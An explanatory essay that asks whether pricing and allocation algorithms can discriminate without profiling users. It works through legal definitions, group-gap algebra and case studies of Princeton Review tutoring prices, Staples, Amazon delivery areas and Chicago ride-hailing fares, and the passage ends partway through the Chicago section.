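# Can a pricing or allocation algorithm discriminate if it does not profile its users?

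## What "neutral", "profiling" and "discriminatory" mean

Pricing algorithms set what people pay, and allocation algorithms decide who gets something scarce, such as a delivery slot, a work shift or a grant. Some of them use detailed records about each user. Others use only circumstances, such as where a trip starts, what time it is or which product is in the basket. An algorithm of the second kind may still discriminate, even though it has no record of whether a user is a woman or a man, a Muslim or a Christian.

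This argument is partly right, but it goes wrong at a fairly specific point, and finding that point takes some care with words. "Profiling" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use, and "discriminate" has at least three meanings that people switch between without noticing.

### Profiling, and two kinds of restraint

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability and movements. British law has the same wording. *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, a guidance page from the ICO, the British data regulator, describes profiling as analysing someone's personality, behaviour,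 interests and habits to make predictions or decisions about them.

Processing personal data is profiling only if it is done to evaluate someone. A grocer who stores a customer's address for deliveries handles personal data but does not evaluate the customer. If the grocer also feeds the address into a model that estimates the highest price the customer will accept, that is profiling. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, announced a recommendation on profiling in *Profiling should not harm human rights nor democratic societies*, which warns that profiling can put people into predetermined categories, very often without their knowledge.

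A *profile-free* system bases its decisions on the place, the time, the product or the transaction, or makes them at random, and evaluates no individual. A bus network with zone fares is a simple example. An *attribute-blind* system may use any personal data except protected characteristics, the traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as ethnicity, sex, religion or disability. A bank model that scores applicants on income, employer and repayment history but leaves out race is attribute-blind, even though it profiles them closely.

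Attribute-blind and profile-free systems are easy to confuse, because the operator of either can say "we don't look at who you are". Being profile-free is the stricter condition. A profile-free system takes in almost nothing about anyone, so it is nearly always attribute-blind as well, but many attribute-blind systems profile their users. Evidence that attribute-blindness fails to prevent discrimination therefore doesn't automatically show that avoiding profiling fails too.

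### Three senses of "discriminate"

Economists use the word "discrimination" without implying wrongdoing. A seller practises price discrimination by charging buyers different prices for the same thing for reasons other than a difference in cost. Student discounts on cinema tickets are an example.

In a second sense, common in statistics and in the press, a system discriminates if groups fare differently under it. The measure here is the *group gap*, the difference between two groups' average prices or shares. "Discrimination" can also mean a breach of the law.

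Each of these can occur without the others. The student ticket is price discrimination and is usually lawful. A delivery surcharge that exactly covers the extra fuel is not price discrimination in the economist's sense, but one ethnic group may still pay more on average because of it. A landlord who turns away an applicant because of her ethnicity breaks the law even if the building's tenants have the same ethnic mix as the city.

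The law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, *direct discrimination*, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the EU's Racial Equality Directive, under which direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The paper gives the example of a company that announces it will not recruit people of a certain ethnicity. The American counterpart is *disparate treatment*.

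*Indirect discrimination* can arise when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is still lawful if it has a sufficient *justification*, meaning that its defender can show it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. That defence is weaker if there is a *less discriminatory alternative*, another rule that serves the same aim with a smaller gap between groups. The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is *disparate impact*. Intent is not required. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that an organisation can face a fine in Europe for indirect discrimination that it, or its AI system, caused by accident.

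Whether the EU directives apply also depends on the trait and the setting. They cover six protected characteristics in employment but only gender and racial or ethnic origin in goods and services, though member states may go further. The directives therefore don't cover a grocery price that burdens older people more than younger people, however large the difference.

These definitions already cast doubt on the simplest form of the argument, that an algorithm cannot discriminate if it does not profile its users. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses *James v Eastleigh*, a British case about a swimming pool that gave free entry to anyone who had reached the statutory retirement age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a woman of 61 swam free and a man of 61 paid. The pool's rule did not mention sex or involve any prediction about swimmers,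 but it was direct discrimination because only men were disadvantaged by it. A turnstile with a card reader could apply the same rule today without profiling anyone.

The pool is not quite a profile-free system, because it checked a fact about the person at the door, even though it evaluated nothing. The harder question is whether a rule that uses no personal facts can discriminate.

### A group gap without a profile

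Suppose a shop sets its delivery price from a single neutral input z, here the delivery area, and charges p(z). Write P(z|A) for the share of group A that lives in area z, and assume that everyone orders once. Group A's average price is then the price in each area, weighted by the share of the group living there:

$$\bar p_A=\sum_z p(z)\,P(z\mid A)$$

The same goes for group B. Subtracting one average from the other gives the group gap:

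$$\bar p_B-\bar p_A=\sum_z p(z)\,\bigl[P(z\mid B)-P(z\mid A)\bigr]$$

In a numerical example, delivery costs €10 in area 1 and €12 in area 2, and the proportions of the two groups differ between the areas.

| | Share in area 1 (€10) | Share in area 2 (€12) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | €10.40 |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | €11.40 |

Group A's average is 0.8 × €10 + 0.2 × €12 = €10.40, and group B's is 0.3 × €10 + 0.7 × €12 = €11.40, so the gap is €1. With only two areas, the gap equals the price difference (€2) times the difference in the shares of each group living in the more expensive area (0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5).

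In this example, next-door neighbours always pay the same price, whatever their group. The entire one-euro gap between the groups comes from where their members live, and the shop does not know or ask who lives where.

Group B does not have to be the majority in the more expensive area either. If B is only a tenth of the population, then 7% of the population are B members in area 2 and 18% are A members there. B makes up only 28% of the area's residents, but the gap is still €1. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes a closely related case in its catalogue of practices to guard against. One entry is redlining, the refusal of financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of color or poor. Another generalises redlining to a firm that cuts off a segment of the population in which a protected group is merely over-represented.

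When does the gap disappear? Let G be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, and let β be B's share of the customers. The average of p × G over all customers is β times B's average price. The average price over everyone is β times B's average plus (1 − β) times A's. Putting these into the definition of covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,G)=E[pG]-E[p]\,E[G]=\beta(1-\beta)\,(\bar p_B-\bar p_A)$$

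If both groups have members, β(1 − β) is positive. The gap is therefore zero exactly when the covariance is zero, meaning that price and group membership are uncorrelated.

Two groups can pay the same average price in several ways. The shop can charge one price everywhere, or the groups may happen to live in the same proportions in every area. The differences may also cancel out. If all of group A lives where delivery costs €12, while half of group B pays €10 and half pays €14, both groups pay €12 on average. A price drawn at random for each customer is uncorrelated with group by design, though chance can still produce a gap in a small sample.

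*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes *demographic parity*, a condition that requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as zero correlation between the two. For prices, independence is stricter. If members of one group pay either €10 or €14, averaging €12, and members of the other all pay €12, the correlation is zero but the groups do not have parity.

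The derivation doesn't depend on z being impersonal, so the algebra is the same if z is a credit score instead of a delivery area. Doing without profiles therefore does not close the gap by itself. It changes which inputs are available, and the gap then depends on how those inputs correlate with group membership. In practice the correlation is rarely exactly zero. Tschantz (2022) remarks in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that many variables will have at least a weak correlation with something like race. We should therefore expect some gap from almost any rule that varies with place or time, and the interesting questions are how large it is and what causes it.

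The gap does not show what caused it. Area 2 may be more expensive because it is far from the depot, because residents have no other shop, or because the owner dislikes group B. Any of these could produce the same table. Hardt and colleagues proved a similar general result for prediction. Tests that use only the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group cannot distinguish certain cases with different underlying structures, even where people would judge their fairness differently.

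They also warn against treating parity as fairness. A firm could pass a parity test by accepting the same proportion of applicants from two groups, while choosing qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. And if two groups default on loans at different rates, even a perfect predictor of default would violate parity. So comparing the groups' acceptance rates is not enough to show whether a firm treated them fairly.

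### What people mean by a proxy

The usual next step is to call area a "proxy" for ethnicity. In the broadest sense, a proxy is a seemingly neutral piece of information that is correlated with a protected characteristic. But people use the word to make different accusations, some much more serious than others, and Tschantz's survey of the literature helps to separate them.

Sometimes people mean only that two variables are correlated. Tschantz calls this the *capacity* of one variable to recreate another, and it comes in degrees. The delivery area has some capacity to reveal group membership, since a customer in area 2 is more likely than average to belong to B.

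Correlation with a protected trait is weak grounds for calling a variable a stand-in for that trait. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, used to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The allele is associated with race, so the test result is too, but it would be odd to call the test a stand-in for race when it bears on the disease much more directly than race does. There is also no agreed level at which correlation becomes suspicious. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites interviews in which lending practitioners described sorting variables into green, yellow and red lists, and complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics.

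American law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination more narrowly, as a subset of disparate impact, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the firm at least partly because of that disproportionate harm. Their example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which are genetic variants that strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership serves as a proxy for genetic risk.

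Prince and Schwarcz think membership of the Facebook group is probably not also a proxy for race, even though the higher premiums would fall mostly on African Americans. They offer a statistical test. Adding the applicants' genetic predisposition to the model should stop membership from predicting claims. Adding their race instead should leave membership as predictive as before, assuming that things like income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. The racial disparity is real, but on this account it is coincidental, because it plays no part in making membership useful for predicting claims.

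In its strongest and original sense, a proxy is a deliberate stand-in for a trait such as race. Redlining is the standard example. According to Prince and Schwarcz, when mid-twentieth-century American laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many responded by refusing to serve predominantly African American areas. This is disparate treatment because the firm chooses the neutral criterion in order to target the group.

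They also cite a 1993 Supreme Court case, *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins*, in which a company fired an employee whose pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service and age are distinct, though correlated, so firing someone over the pension was not in itself age discrimination. The case would have been different if the employer had singled out people with a certain pension status on the assumption that they were likely to be old.

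All of these meanings can apply to the shop with two delivery areas. If area 2 costs more because the depot is far away, area is a proxy only in the sense that it correlates with membership of B. Suppose instead that the shop tried various prices and found that customers in area 2 will pay €12. Suppose also that they will pay this because members of B have few other places to buy the food they need. Area is then useful to the shop because it tracks B, which looks like proxy discrimination on Prince and Schwarcz's definition. If the owner drew the boundary to charge B more, it is deliberate proxy discrimination. The price list is the same in all three cases, and the shop doesn't profile customers in any of them, just as redlining required only a map.

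### What blindness can and cannot do

Computer scientists use the term *fairness through unawareness* for the idea that an algorithm is fair if it ignores a trait, and hardly any of them still accept it. Later authors have repeated the objection made by Dwork and colleagues, who called the idea "fairness through blindness". Other data can contain a *redundant encoding* of the missing trait, so an explicit test for group membership can be replaced by a different test that is equivalent in practice. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting the field in which he states his own preference would have hidden very little.

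Weerts and colleagues show how ordinary the problem is with a dataset from the 1994 US census that researchers very often use to train models to predict income. The dataset has a column for sex and another for each person's relationship to the householder, which includes "husband" and "wife" among its possible entries. Almost all the husbands in the data are male and almost all the wives are female, so deleting the sex column still leaves the relationship column to reveal their sex.

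Sometimes a combination of columns reveals a trait that no single column does. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Having attended the school reveals little about a person's sex, and neither does being above a certain age, but anyone who meets both conditions is a man.

Blindness also fails for a more basic reason, which does not depend on reconstructing the protected trait. If the outcome a model predicts is associated with the trait, any sufficiently accurate prediction will reproduce the association. Prince and Schwarcz add that a learning system denied a predictive trait will tend to find substitutes, and that removing the obvious ones only leads it to less obvious ones. Recent work is bluntly critical of the approach; *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), for example, calls it ineffective.

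Less of this applies to a system with no profiles than one might think. The redundant-encoding argument is about models that have many facts about each person and can infer a withheld fact from the others. A price list for two delivery areas has no such facts, and produces a gap between groups simply because they are unevenly distributed across the areas. Someone defending a profile-free system may be right that it cannot infer anyone's ethnicity, but that does not remove the €1 gap.

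Blindness to a protected trait does rule out using that trait openly, which is the oldest and crudest form of discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, rejects unawareness as a guarantee of fairness but accepts that it helps to reduce explicit bias. Unawareness also has legal value, at least in the United States, where most scholars, according to Weerts and colleagues, have assumed that leaving protected characteristics out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless somebody chose the other inputs in order to harm a group. European law is stricter, as the swimming pool case shows.

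Unlike a system that is merely blind, one without profiles cannot use a person's history against them or infer that a particular customer is desperate. If it uses a fixed rule rather than a random draw, it also gives the same answer to any two people who make the same request at the same place and time. Dwork and colleagues took a principle much like this, that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, as their basic definition of fairness, but they insisted that someone has to decide which people count as similar for each task. A zone fare counts people at the same stop as similar, and a critic of the fare will dispute that comparison.

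Not profiling customers also makes a group gap harder to measure. Calculating the gap requires knowing how each group is distributed over the inputs, and a firm that records nothing about its customers does not know this. Even lenders, who record a great deal, rarely observe protected characteristics directly. Sharma notes that they usually estimate them, often from surnames and addresses. Prices that depend only on location are easier to check, because census figures on who lives where can supply the shares in the formula. These shares are approximate, since residents and customers are not quite the same people. An outsider with the price list and a map can then estimate the gap without customer records.

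## Prices and delivery areas set by postcode

In the summer of 2015, two groups of outsiders made this kind of estimate for The Princeton Review, an American company that prepares students for the SAT, a university admissions test. The company sold one-to-one tutoring online, and customers had to enter their ZIP code, the American postcode, before seeing a price. Journalists had already found that the office-supplies chain Staples varied its prices by place, and in 2016 they examined Amazon's delivery maps. These cases are old, so they are better evidence of how such rules work than of what the companies do today. A dispute over Amazon deliveries in Washington, D.C., did not end until October 2026.

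### Online tutoring at The Princeton Review

Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, first looked for hotel prices that varied with the customer's location. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, he found little, so he turned to websites that required a ZIP code, suspecting that they might use it to discriminate.

The web address of The Princeton Review's price page ended in a ZIP code. In *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and fellow students describe a program that entered each of the 32,989 ZIP codes on a 2010 census list into that address and saved every page. On 8 and 9 August 2015, the cheapest package, called Private, cost $2,760 in 74.2% of ZIP codes, $3,000 in 18.1% and $3,240 in 7.7%. The students did not compare the prices with ethnicity or income, and they wrote, "We do not know why these prices differ,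 only that they do."

Three ProPublica journalists improved the students' program and collected prices for all three tutoring packages in July and August. Each package provided 24 hours of tutoring.

| Package | Lowest price | Second level | Third level | Fourth level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | $2,760 | $3,000 | $3,240 | none |
| Master | $3,960 | $4,320 | $5,160 | none |
| Premier | $6,600 | $7,200 | $7,800 | $8,400 |

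Larson, Mattu and Angwin, in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, matched the Premier prices to census figures on race, household income and education. They left out 6,252 of 33,144 census areas because the figures were missing or too uncertain. They used a regression to estimate how the odds of a higher price changed with each characteristic while holding the others fixed, and it linked higher prices to income and the Asian share of the population. They then counted residents and found that Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other residents to live in an area where Premier cost more than $6,600.

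ProPublica also reported that Asians made up 4.9% of the American population but more than 8% of the population of the higher-priced areas. This is the same finding in another form. If a is the Asian share of the whole population and s the Asian share in the higher-priced areas, the ratio of the two groups' chances of living in such an area is

$$R=\frac{s/a}{(1-s)/(1-a)}$$

With a = 0.049, the ratio is about 1.7 if the share s is 8%, and 1.8 if it is 8.5%. The proportion of the country living in higher-priced areas cancels out, so we can't infer from the ratio how common the higher prices were.

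The ratio also doesn't measure how much more anyone paid, though people have misread it that way. *Investigation Plan*, Sweeney's 2019 proposal to repeat the research, at one point describes Asians as likely to pay almost twice as much as other groups. The highest Premier price was 27% above the lowest, so the average gap must have been smaller. Suppose that 30% of non-Asian residents and 54% of Asian residents lived where Premier cost $7,200, and everyone else lived where it cost $6,600. The ratio would be 1.8 and the average gap $144. These invented proportions show how a large ratio can accompany a modest difference in price. The real figures also describe residents, not buyers.

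Differences in income do not fully explain why Asian Americans saw higher prices. People in areas with a median household income above $73,632 were about twice as likely to face a higher price as people elsewhere, so Larson and colleagues divided the areas at the national median income of $53,046 and repeated the comparison in each group. The ratio was 1.4 in the richer group and 2.2 in the poorer group. In one ZIP code in Flushing, a neighbourhood of New York, 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884, yet customers there saw the highest price, while affluent neighbourhoods in Dallas got the lowest.

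Income therefore doesn't fully explain the disparity, but region might explain much of it. Prices were often the same across large areas. All of New York City and Long Island had the top Premier price, most of California had the second level, and San Diego had the lowest. Flushing had the top price because all of New York City did, including its white neighbourhoods. ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box* compares a Houston ZIP code that had a relatively large Asian population and a Premier price of $7,200 with a Dallas ZIP code that had a similar income and almost no Asian residents. But rich Dallas neighbourhoods also got the lowest price, so this looks like a difference between Houston and Dallas.

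Larson and colleagues found that leaving New York out made little difference to the result. They did not report a comparison of neighbourhoods within the same pricing region, or of cities with other cities. Such a comparison would probably shrink the ratio considerably. The national disparity would remain, but there would be less reason to suspect the company of singling out Asian neighbourhoods.

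The Princeton Review did not deny the disparity. It told ProPublica that its prices reflected the costs of running the business and the "competitive attributes of the given market", and that its tutors typically lived in the same areas as their students. It pointed out that the higher-priced areas also had more journalists, more people in finance and more Democratic voters. It said that calling such "incidental differences in impact" discrimination was a misunderstanding of the word. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026), in *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, used the case in a lecture on EU law and answered the legal question with "It depends".

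It is unclear whether the company ever dropped the scheme. By November 2019 its website worked differently, and Sweeney could not repeat the original method. The site now seemed to work out a visitor's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In one of her few trials, two browsers on the same computer in Massachusetts showed different prices for the same service, but in another the price was the same from Massachusetts and California.

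### Staples and the distance to a rival's shop

The Staples case is simpler because reporters found a likely rule behind the prices. In December 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* tested more than 1,000 randomly selected products on the company's website. Prices varied for about a third of them, mostly with the visitor's presumed ZIP code, and the discounted prices averaged 8% lower, according to a summary by the financial advisory firm Palisades Hudson. Newser's *Shopping Online?* repeats an example in which one shopper saw a stapler for $14.29 and another, a few miles away, saw it for $15.79.

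VentureBeat reported that the biggest factor in the price Staples' website showed was whether the customer was within about 20 miles of a rival such as OfficeMax or Office Depot. Customers near a rival got the discount. In ZIP codes that had a Staples shop but were far from a competitor's, the website showed the higher price 86% of the time, according to BGR (2012).

People in lower-income ZIP codes tended to see the higher prices. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. Rural customers may have to travel for hours to reach another shop, while customers in a large city can easily go elsewhere, and rural Americans are poorer on average. The finding concerns income, so showing that an ethnic group also paid more would have required matching the prices with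 census data on ethnicity, as ProPublica later did for tutoring.

Staples confirmed that different users saw different prices but did not explain its algorithm in detail. The companies in the investigation said their online prices mirrored those in physical shops and reflected local business costs, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. It is unclear whether Staples later changed its rule.

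### Amazon's delivery maps

Amazon charged all members of Prime, its subscription service, the same annual fee, but how quickly they could get a parcel depended on their address. In April 2016, Bloomberg journalists Spencer Soper and David Ingold published an analysis of where members could get free same-day delivery. Amazon's web page showed only whether a given ZIP code qualified, but the page's source code contained the full list. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes how the team overlaid the delivery boundaries on census areas and calculated what share of each group lived inside them.

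MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with same-day delivery. Fortune (2016) reported that Boston's Roxbury neighborhood, whose population was about 59% Black and 15% white, had no same-day delivery, although all the ZIP codes bordering it did.

Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quotes an Amazon vice president as saying, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." The company said that it considered the concentration of Prime members, the distance to its warehouses and whether it could find delivery partners. Bloomberg found no evidence that race was a criterion. Less than a week after the report, Amazon promised to add Roxbury, GeekWire wrote, and the company later promised to serve Chicago's South Side and the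 Bronx.

A more recent dispute concerned slower delivery for the same fee. In June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own vans in two Washington, D.C., ZIP codes and left deliveries there to the postal service and carriers such as UPS. Most residents were Black, and many had low incomes, according to Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024). *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's December 2024 announcement of the lawsuit, reports about 48,000 Prime members in the two areas. In 2021 more than 72% of their Prime parcels arrived within two days. By 2023 that had fallen to about 25%, while the citywide figure had risen to over 74%.

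An Amazon spokeswoman said the company made the exclusion for safety, citing "specific and targeted acts" against its drivers, according to Newser's *DC Sues Amazon Over Deliveries in Black ZIP Codes*. Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026. On 1 October it agreed to refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay $1 million in penalties, according to the official announcement reproduced in Prince Of Petworth's *DC AG* (2026). The Attorney General had sued under consumer protection law because Amazon hid the change from its members, so the case did not decide whether the exclusion was discriminatory.

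### From segregation to a price gap

Residential segregation makes a postcode informative about ethnicity. By ProPublica's figures, 4.9% of Americans were Asian, compared with 70.5% of residents of the Flushing ZIP code. Solon Barocas, then a researcher at Princeton University, told Fortune (2015) that removing the ZIP code isn't always an option, because location is too important in real estate, for instance. A delivery company also needs its customers' addresses.

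Segregation does not change a price by itself. The seller also has to charge for something that differs from place to place, such as the cost of serving customers or how easily they can go elsewhere. A standard result in economics combines the two. Let c be the cost of supplying one more unit in area z, and let ε be the elasticity of demand there, which is roughly the percentage of sales the seller loses by raising the price 1%. A seller that sets a separate price in each area to maximise profit will charge

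$$p_z=c_z\,\frac{\varepsilon_z}{\varepsilon_z-1},\qquad \varepsilon_z>1$$

In the formula, the price rises with cost and falls as customers become more willing to buy elsewhere, and ethnicity does not appear. If the Staples stapler cost the company $10 to supply in either place, a price of $14.29 would maximise profit where a 1% price increase lost 3.3% of sales, and $15.79 would where it lost 2.7%. So a fairly small difference in customers' alternatives is enough to produce the two prices the *Journal* found.

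The seller does not need to know why customers stay. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that The Princeton Review may have tried different prices in different areas and kept the higher ones where people continued to buy. This is a guess about the company, but an algorithm that works this way would move towards the prices in the formula without any data on competitors or ethnicity.

Even where neighbourhoods are segregated, postcode pricing creates a price gap between groups only if prices are correlated with group membership, and segregation alone doesn't determine which group pays more. Tutoring tended to cost more in richer areas, while Staples' goods tended to cost more in poorer ones.

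Amazon's rule for same-day delivery either included or excluded each area, but the logic was similar. An area with many Prime members close to a warehouse is cheaper to serve per parcel. If Black neighbourhoods had fewer members, perhaps because incomes there were lower, a rule based on membership would exclude them more often. Exclusion could also help keep membership low, since Prime is worth less to someone who can't get the fastest delivery. Soper told Knight Lab that his main lesson from the investigation was that the data companies rely on can be biased.

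### Checking the defence

When a company says that it considered only cost or competition, it implies that it did not use race. That is believable in these cases, because nobody produced evidence to the contrary and a tutoring price that was the same all over New York City was a poor way to target an ethnic group. The company also implies that cost or competition explains the differences between places, which is harder for outsiders to check.

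Economists would count Staples's price differences as price discrimination only if they followed competition rather than cost. The findings support competition as the explanation. They give much less support to cost, since supplying a stapler to two homes a few miles apart should cost about the same.

The Princeton Review mentioned both cost and competition. Vafa and colleagues had argued that online tutoring should cost the same everywhere because the company could draw on the same tutors for every customer. If students got local tutors, as the company implied, that argument fails, and differences in local pay could plausibly explain the prices. But pay may not explain everything. The price of an hour's tutoring differed between the cheapest and most expensive areas by $20 for Private, $50 for Master and $75 for Premier. If pay were the whole explanation, Premier tutors' pay would have to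 vary across the country by almost four times as many dollars as Private tutors' pay. Perhaps it did, if the best tutors in New York were exceptionally expensive. Pay seems less likely to explain the prices in Binghamton, a small city in New York State, where the Private package cost $2,760 in two ZIP codes and $3,000 in two others. The border of a sales region may have run through the city.

To confirm its account, the company would have needed to show what it paid the tutors of online students from each area, where those tutors lived, what its local offices cost and what rivals charged. With those records, an auditor could estimate

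$$p_z=\alpha+\gamma c_z+\delta r_z+\theta s_z+u_z$$

Here c is the local cost, r is the rivals' price, s is the Asian share of the population, and u is the variation the other terms don't explain. If θ is close to zero, areas with the same costs and competition had similar prices regardless of their Asian share, as the company's account implies. A γ near 1 would mean that an extra dollar of cost added about a dollar to the price.

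The auditor would have to be careful, because thousands of ZIP codes shared a price set for a whole region. The 26,892 ZIP codes are therefore closer to a few dozen independent observations, and a regression that treated each one as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of its results. If the account held up, the audit would have explained why Asian residents were more likely to face a higher price, but the disparity would still exist.

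Bloomberg asked Amazon for the number of Prime members in each ZIP code and the locations of its warehouses, but Amazon refused. Both are needed to compare areas that had similar membership and were equally far from a warehouse, and see whether mainly Black areas still got same-day delivery less often. Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion, because Amazon was already delivering on every side of it, but low membership or a lack of delivery partners could still explain it. Amazon's quick reversal suggests that any obstacle was manageable, though a company under public pressure may also accept a route that loses money.

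Testing the safety explanation in Washington would require different records, showing attacks per thousand deliveries in the two ZIP codes and in areas where Amazon kept its own vans. If some of those areas were just as dangerous, safety alone would not explain the choice. It would also help to know whether Amazon had considered a narrower measure, such as avoiding certain streets or hours. The lawsuit did not depend on these questions, because the Attorney General accepted that companies may change their operations to protect employees. The settlement lets Amazon exclude areas again, with safeguards so that customers can make an informed decision about their membership.

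## Ride fares set by supply and demand in Chicago

In the postcode cases, outsiders could collect list prices but did not know who bought what. Chicago, by contrast, has published a record of every ride-hailing trip since November 2018, with the fare, the time and the approximate pick-up and drop-off locations. The records do not include the companies' pricing formulas or any information about the riders. Several researchers have used them to study whether fares are higher in non-white and poor neighbourhoods, and the answer depends heavily on how they measure a fare.

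### How a dynamic fare is formed

A taxi meter charges fixed rates for distance and time. Uber and Lyft do a similar sum, then raise the result when requests outrun the drivers available nearby, which Uber calls surge pricing. In simplified form,

$$F=m_{z,t}\,(b+k\,d+w\,\tau)$$

Here b is a fixed charge, d the distance in miles, τ the time in minutes, k the rate per mile and w the rate per minute. The multiplier m depends on the area z and the moment t, and equals 1 when there are enough drivers. The companies' real formulas are secret and surely more complicated. Every input in this simplified formula describes the trip, so a fare computed this way is profile-free.

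A high multiplier leads some riders to wait or take the bus, and it attracts drivers. This can benefit riders as a whole. *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a research survey, cites a 2025 estimate that surge pricing increases riders' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 3.57% of gross revenue. This estimate is a total for all riders, so those in some districts could still lose.

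Dividing the fare by the distance shows how districts can come to pay different amounts per mile:

$$\frac{F}{d}=m_{z,t}\left(k+w\,\frac{\tau}{d}+\frac{b}{d}\right)$$

A district's fare per mile is higher if drivers are scarce, traffic is slow, or trips are short, because a short trip spreads the fixed charge over fewer miles. Suppose the fixed charge is $2 and the rates are $1 a mile and $0.25 a minute. A two-mile trip that takes 8 minutes costs $6, or $3 a mile. A six-mile trip that takes 18 minutes costs $12.50, or $2.08 a mile. The shorter trip costs 44% more per mile.

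Drivers' prejudice can also raise fares. If drivers avoid a neighbourhood because of who lives there, the multiplier goes up, even though the algorithm has no data on ethnicity. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) notes that Uber lets drivers choose a destination twice a day and receive riders heading that way. Both companies also pay bonuses for working in particular zones, and a Chicago driver told the researchers that low-income areas surged after Uber introduced bonuses elsewhere. Uber directs drivers using demand forecasts based on past trips, so a neighbourhood where high fares discourage trips might later get fewer drivers. These effects are all plausible, but outsiders can't test for them because the companies publish no data on where drivers are.

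### Fares per mile in 1,159 neighbourhoods

Pandey and Caliskan began with 100.7 million trips made between November 2018 and September 2019. They removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million. They matched each trip's start and end to census tracts, areas of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and calculated the average fare per mile for each tract, once for pick-ups and once for drop-offs. The analysis compares 1,159 tracts rather than individual riders, so a tract with a handful of trips counts as much as a busy one.

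To compare tracts they used Cohen's d, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. They chose a threshold t, such as 20% non-white residents, and calculated

$$d(t)=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{below }t}-\bar Y_{\text{above }t}}{\sigma_Y}$$

where Y is the fare per mile and σ its standard deviation. They repeated this for thresholds from the lowest to the highest share in the city and took a weighted average, the combined effect size. A negative number means that fares are *higher* where the trait is more common, which is easy to read the wrong way round.

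The signs are even more confusing because the study's summary describes two traits by their opposites. Its figure of 0.69 for "younger residents" comes from the share of people over 40, and its 0.24 for high education comes from the share with a high school education or less. Both figures are positive because fares are lower where those shares are large. The table shows the main results and the same calculation for travel time per mile.

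| Share of residents who are | Fare per mile, pick-ups | Fare per mile, drop-offs | Time per mile, drop-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Educated to high school level or less | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Not US citizens | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The ethnic difference, at 0.32 standard deviations, is small, and the age difference, at 0.69, is fairly large. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. As a rough guide, if fares in two sets of tracts followed bell curves of equal width, a random tract from the set with the higher average would have a higher fare than a random tract from the other set about 59% of the time for a difference of 0.32, and 69% of the time for 0.69.

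The headline numbers for ethnicity, poverty and age come from drop-offs, while the one for education comes from pick-ups. The education result for drop-offs is only 0.15 and not statistically significant. The ethnicity result for drop-offs is more robust, and stayed between −0.29 and −0.35 when Pandey and Caliskan allowed for errors in the census estimates. In one version of that check, the ethnicity result for pick-ups shrank to −0.13, which is not statistically significant.

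A combined effect size also doesn't show where the difference lies. In the example the researchers use to explain their charts, tracts with less than 5% non-white residents had fares about 1.1 standard deviations below the rest. When the cutoff was 60% non-white residents, the difference was only about 0.15 standard deviations. Much of the ethnic effect may therefore come from low fares in almost entirely white neighbourhoods rather than from a steady rise in fares as the non-white share grows.

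### Scarce drivers, slow traffic or short trips

Busy tracts had much higher fares, as expected with surge pricing. Non-white and poor tracts had fewer trips per square metre, but their fares were higher too. Pandey and Caliskan call this an anomaly and suggest that drivers may be scarce there, perhaps because they fear crime or are prejudiced.

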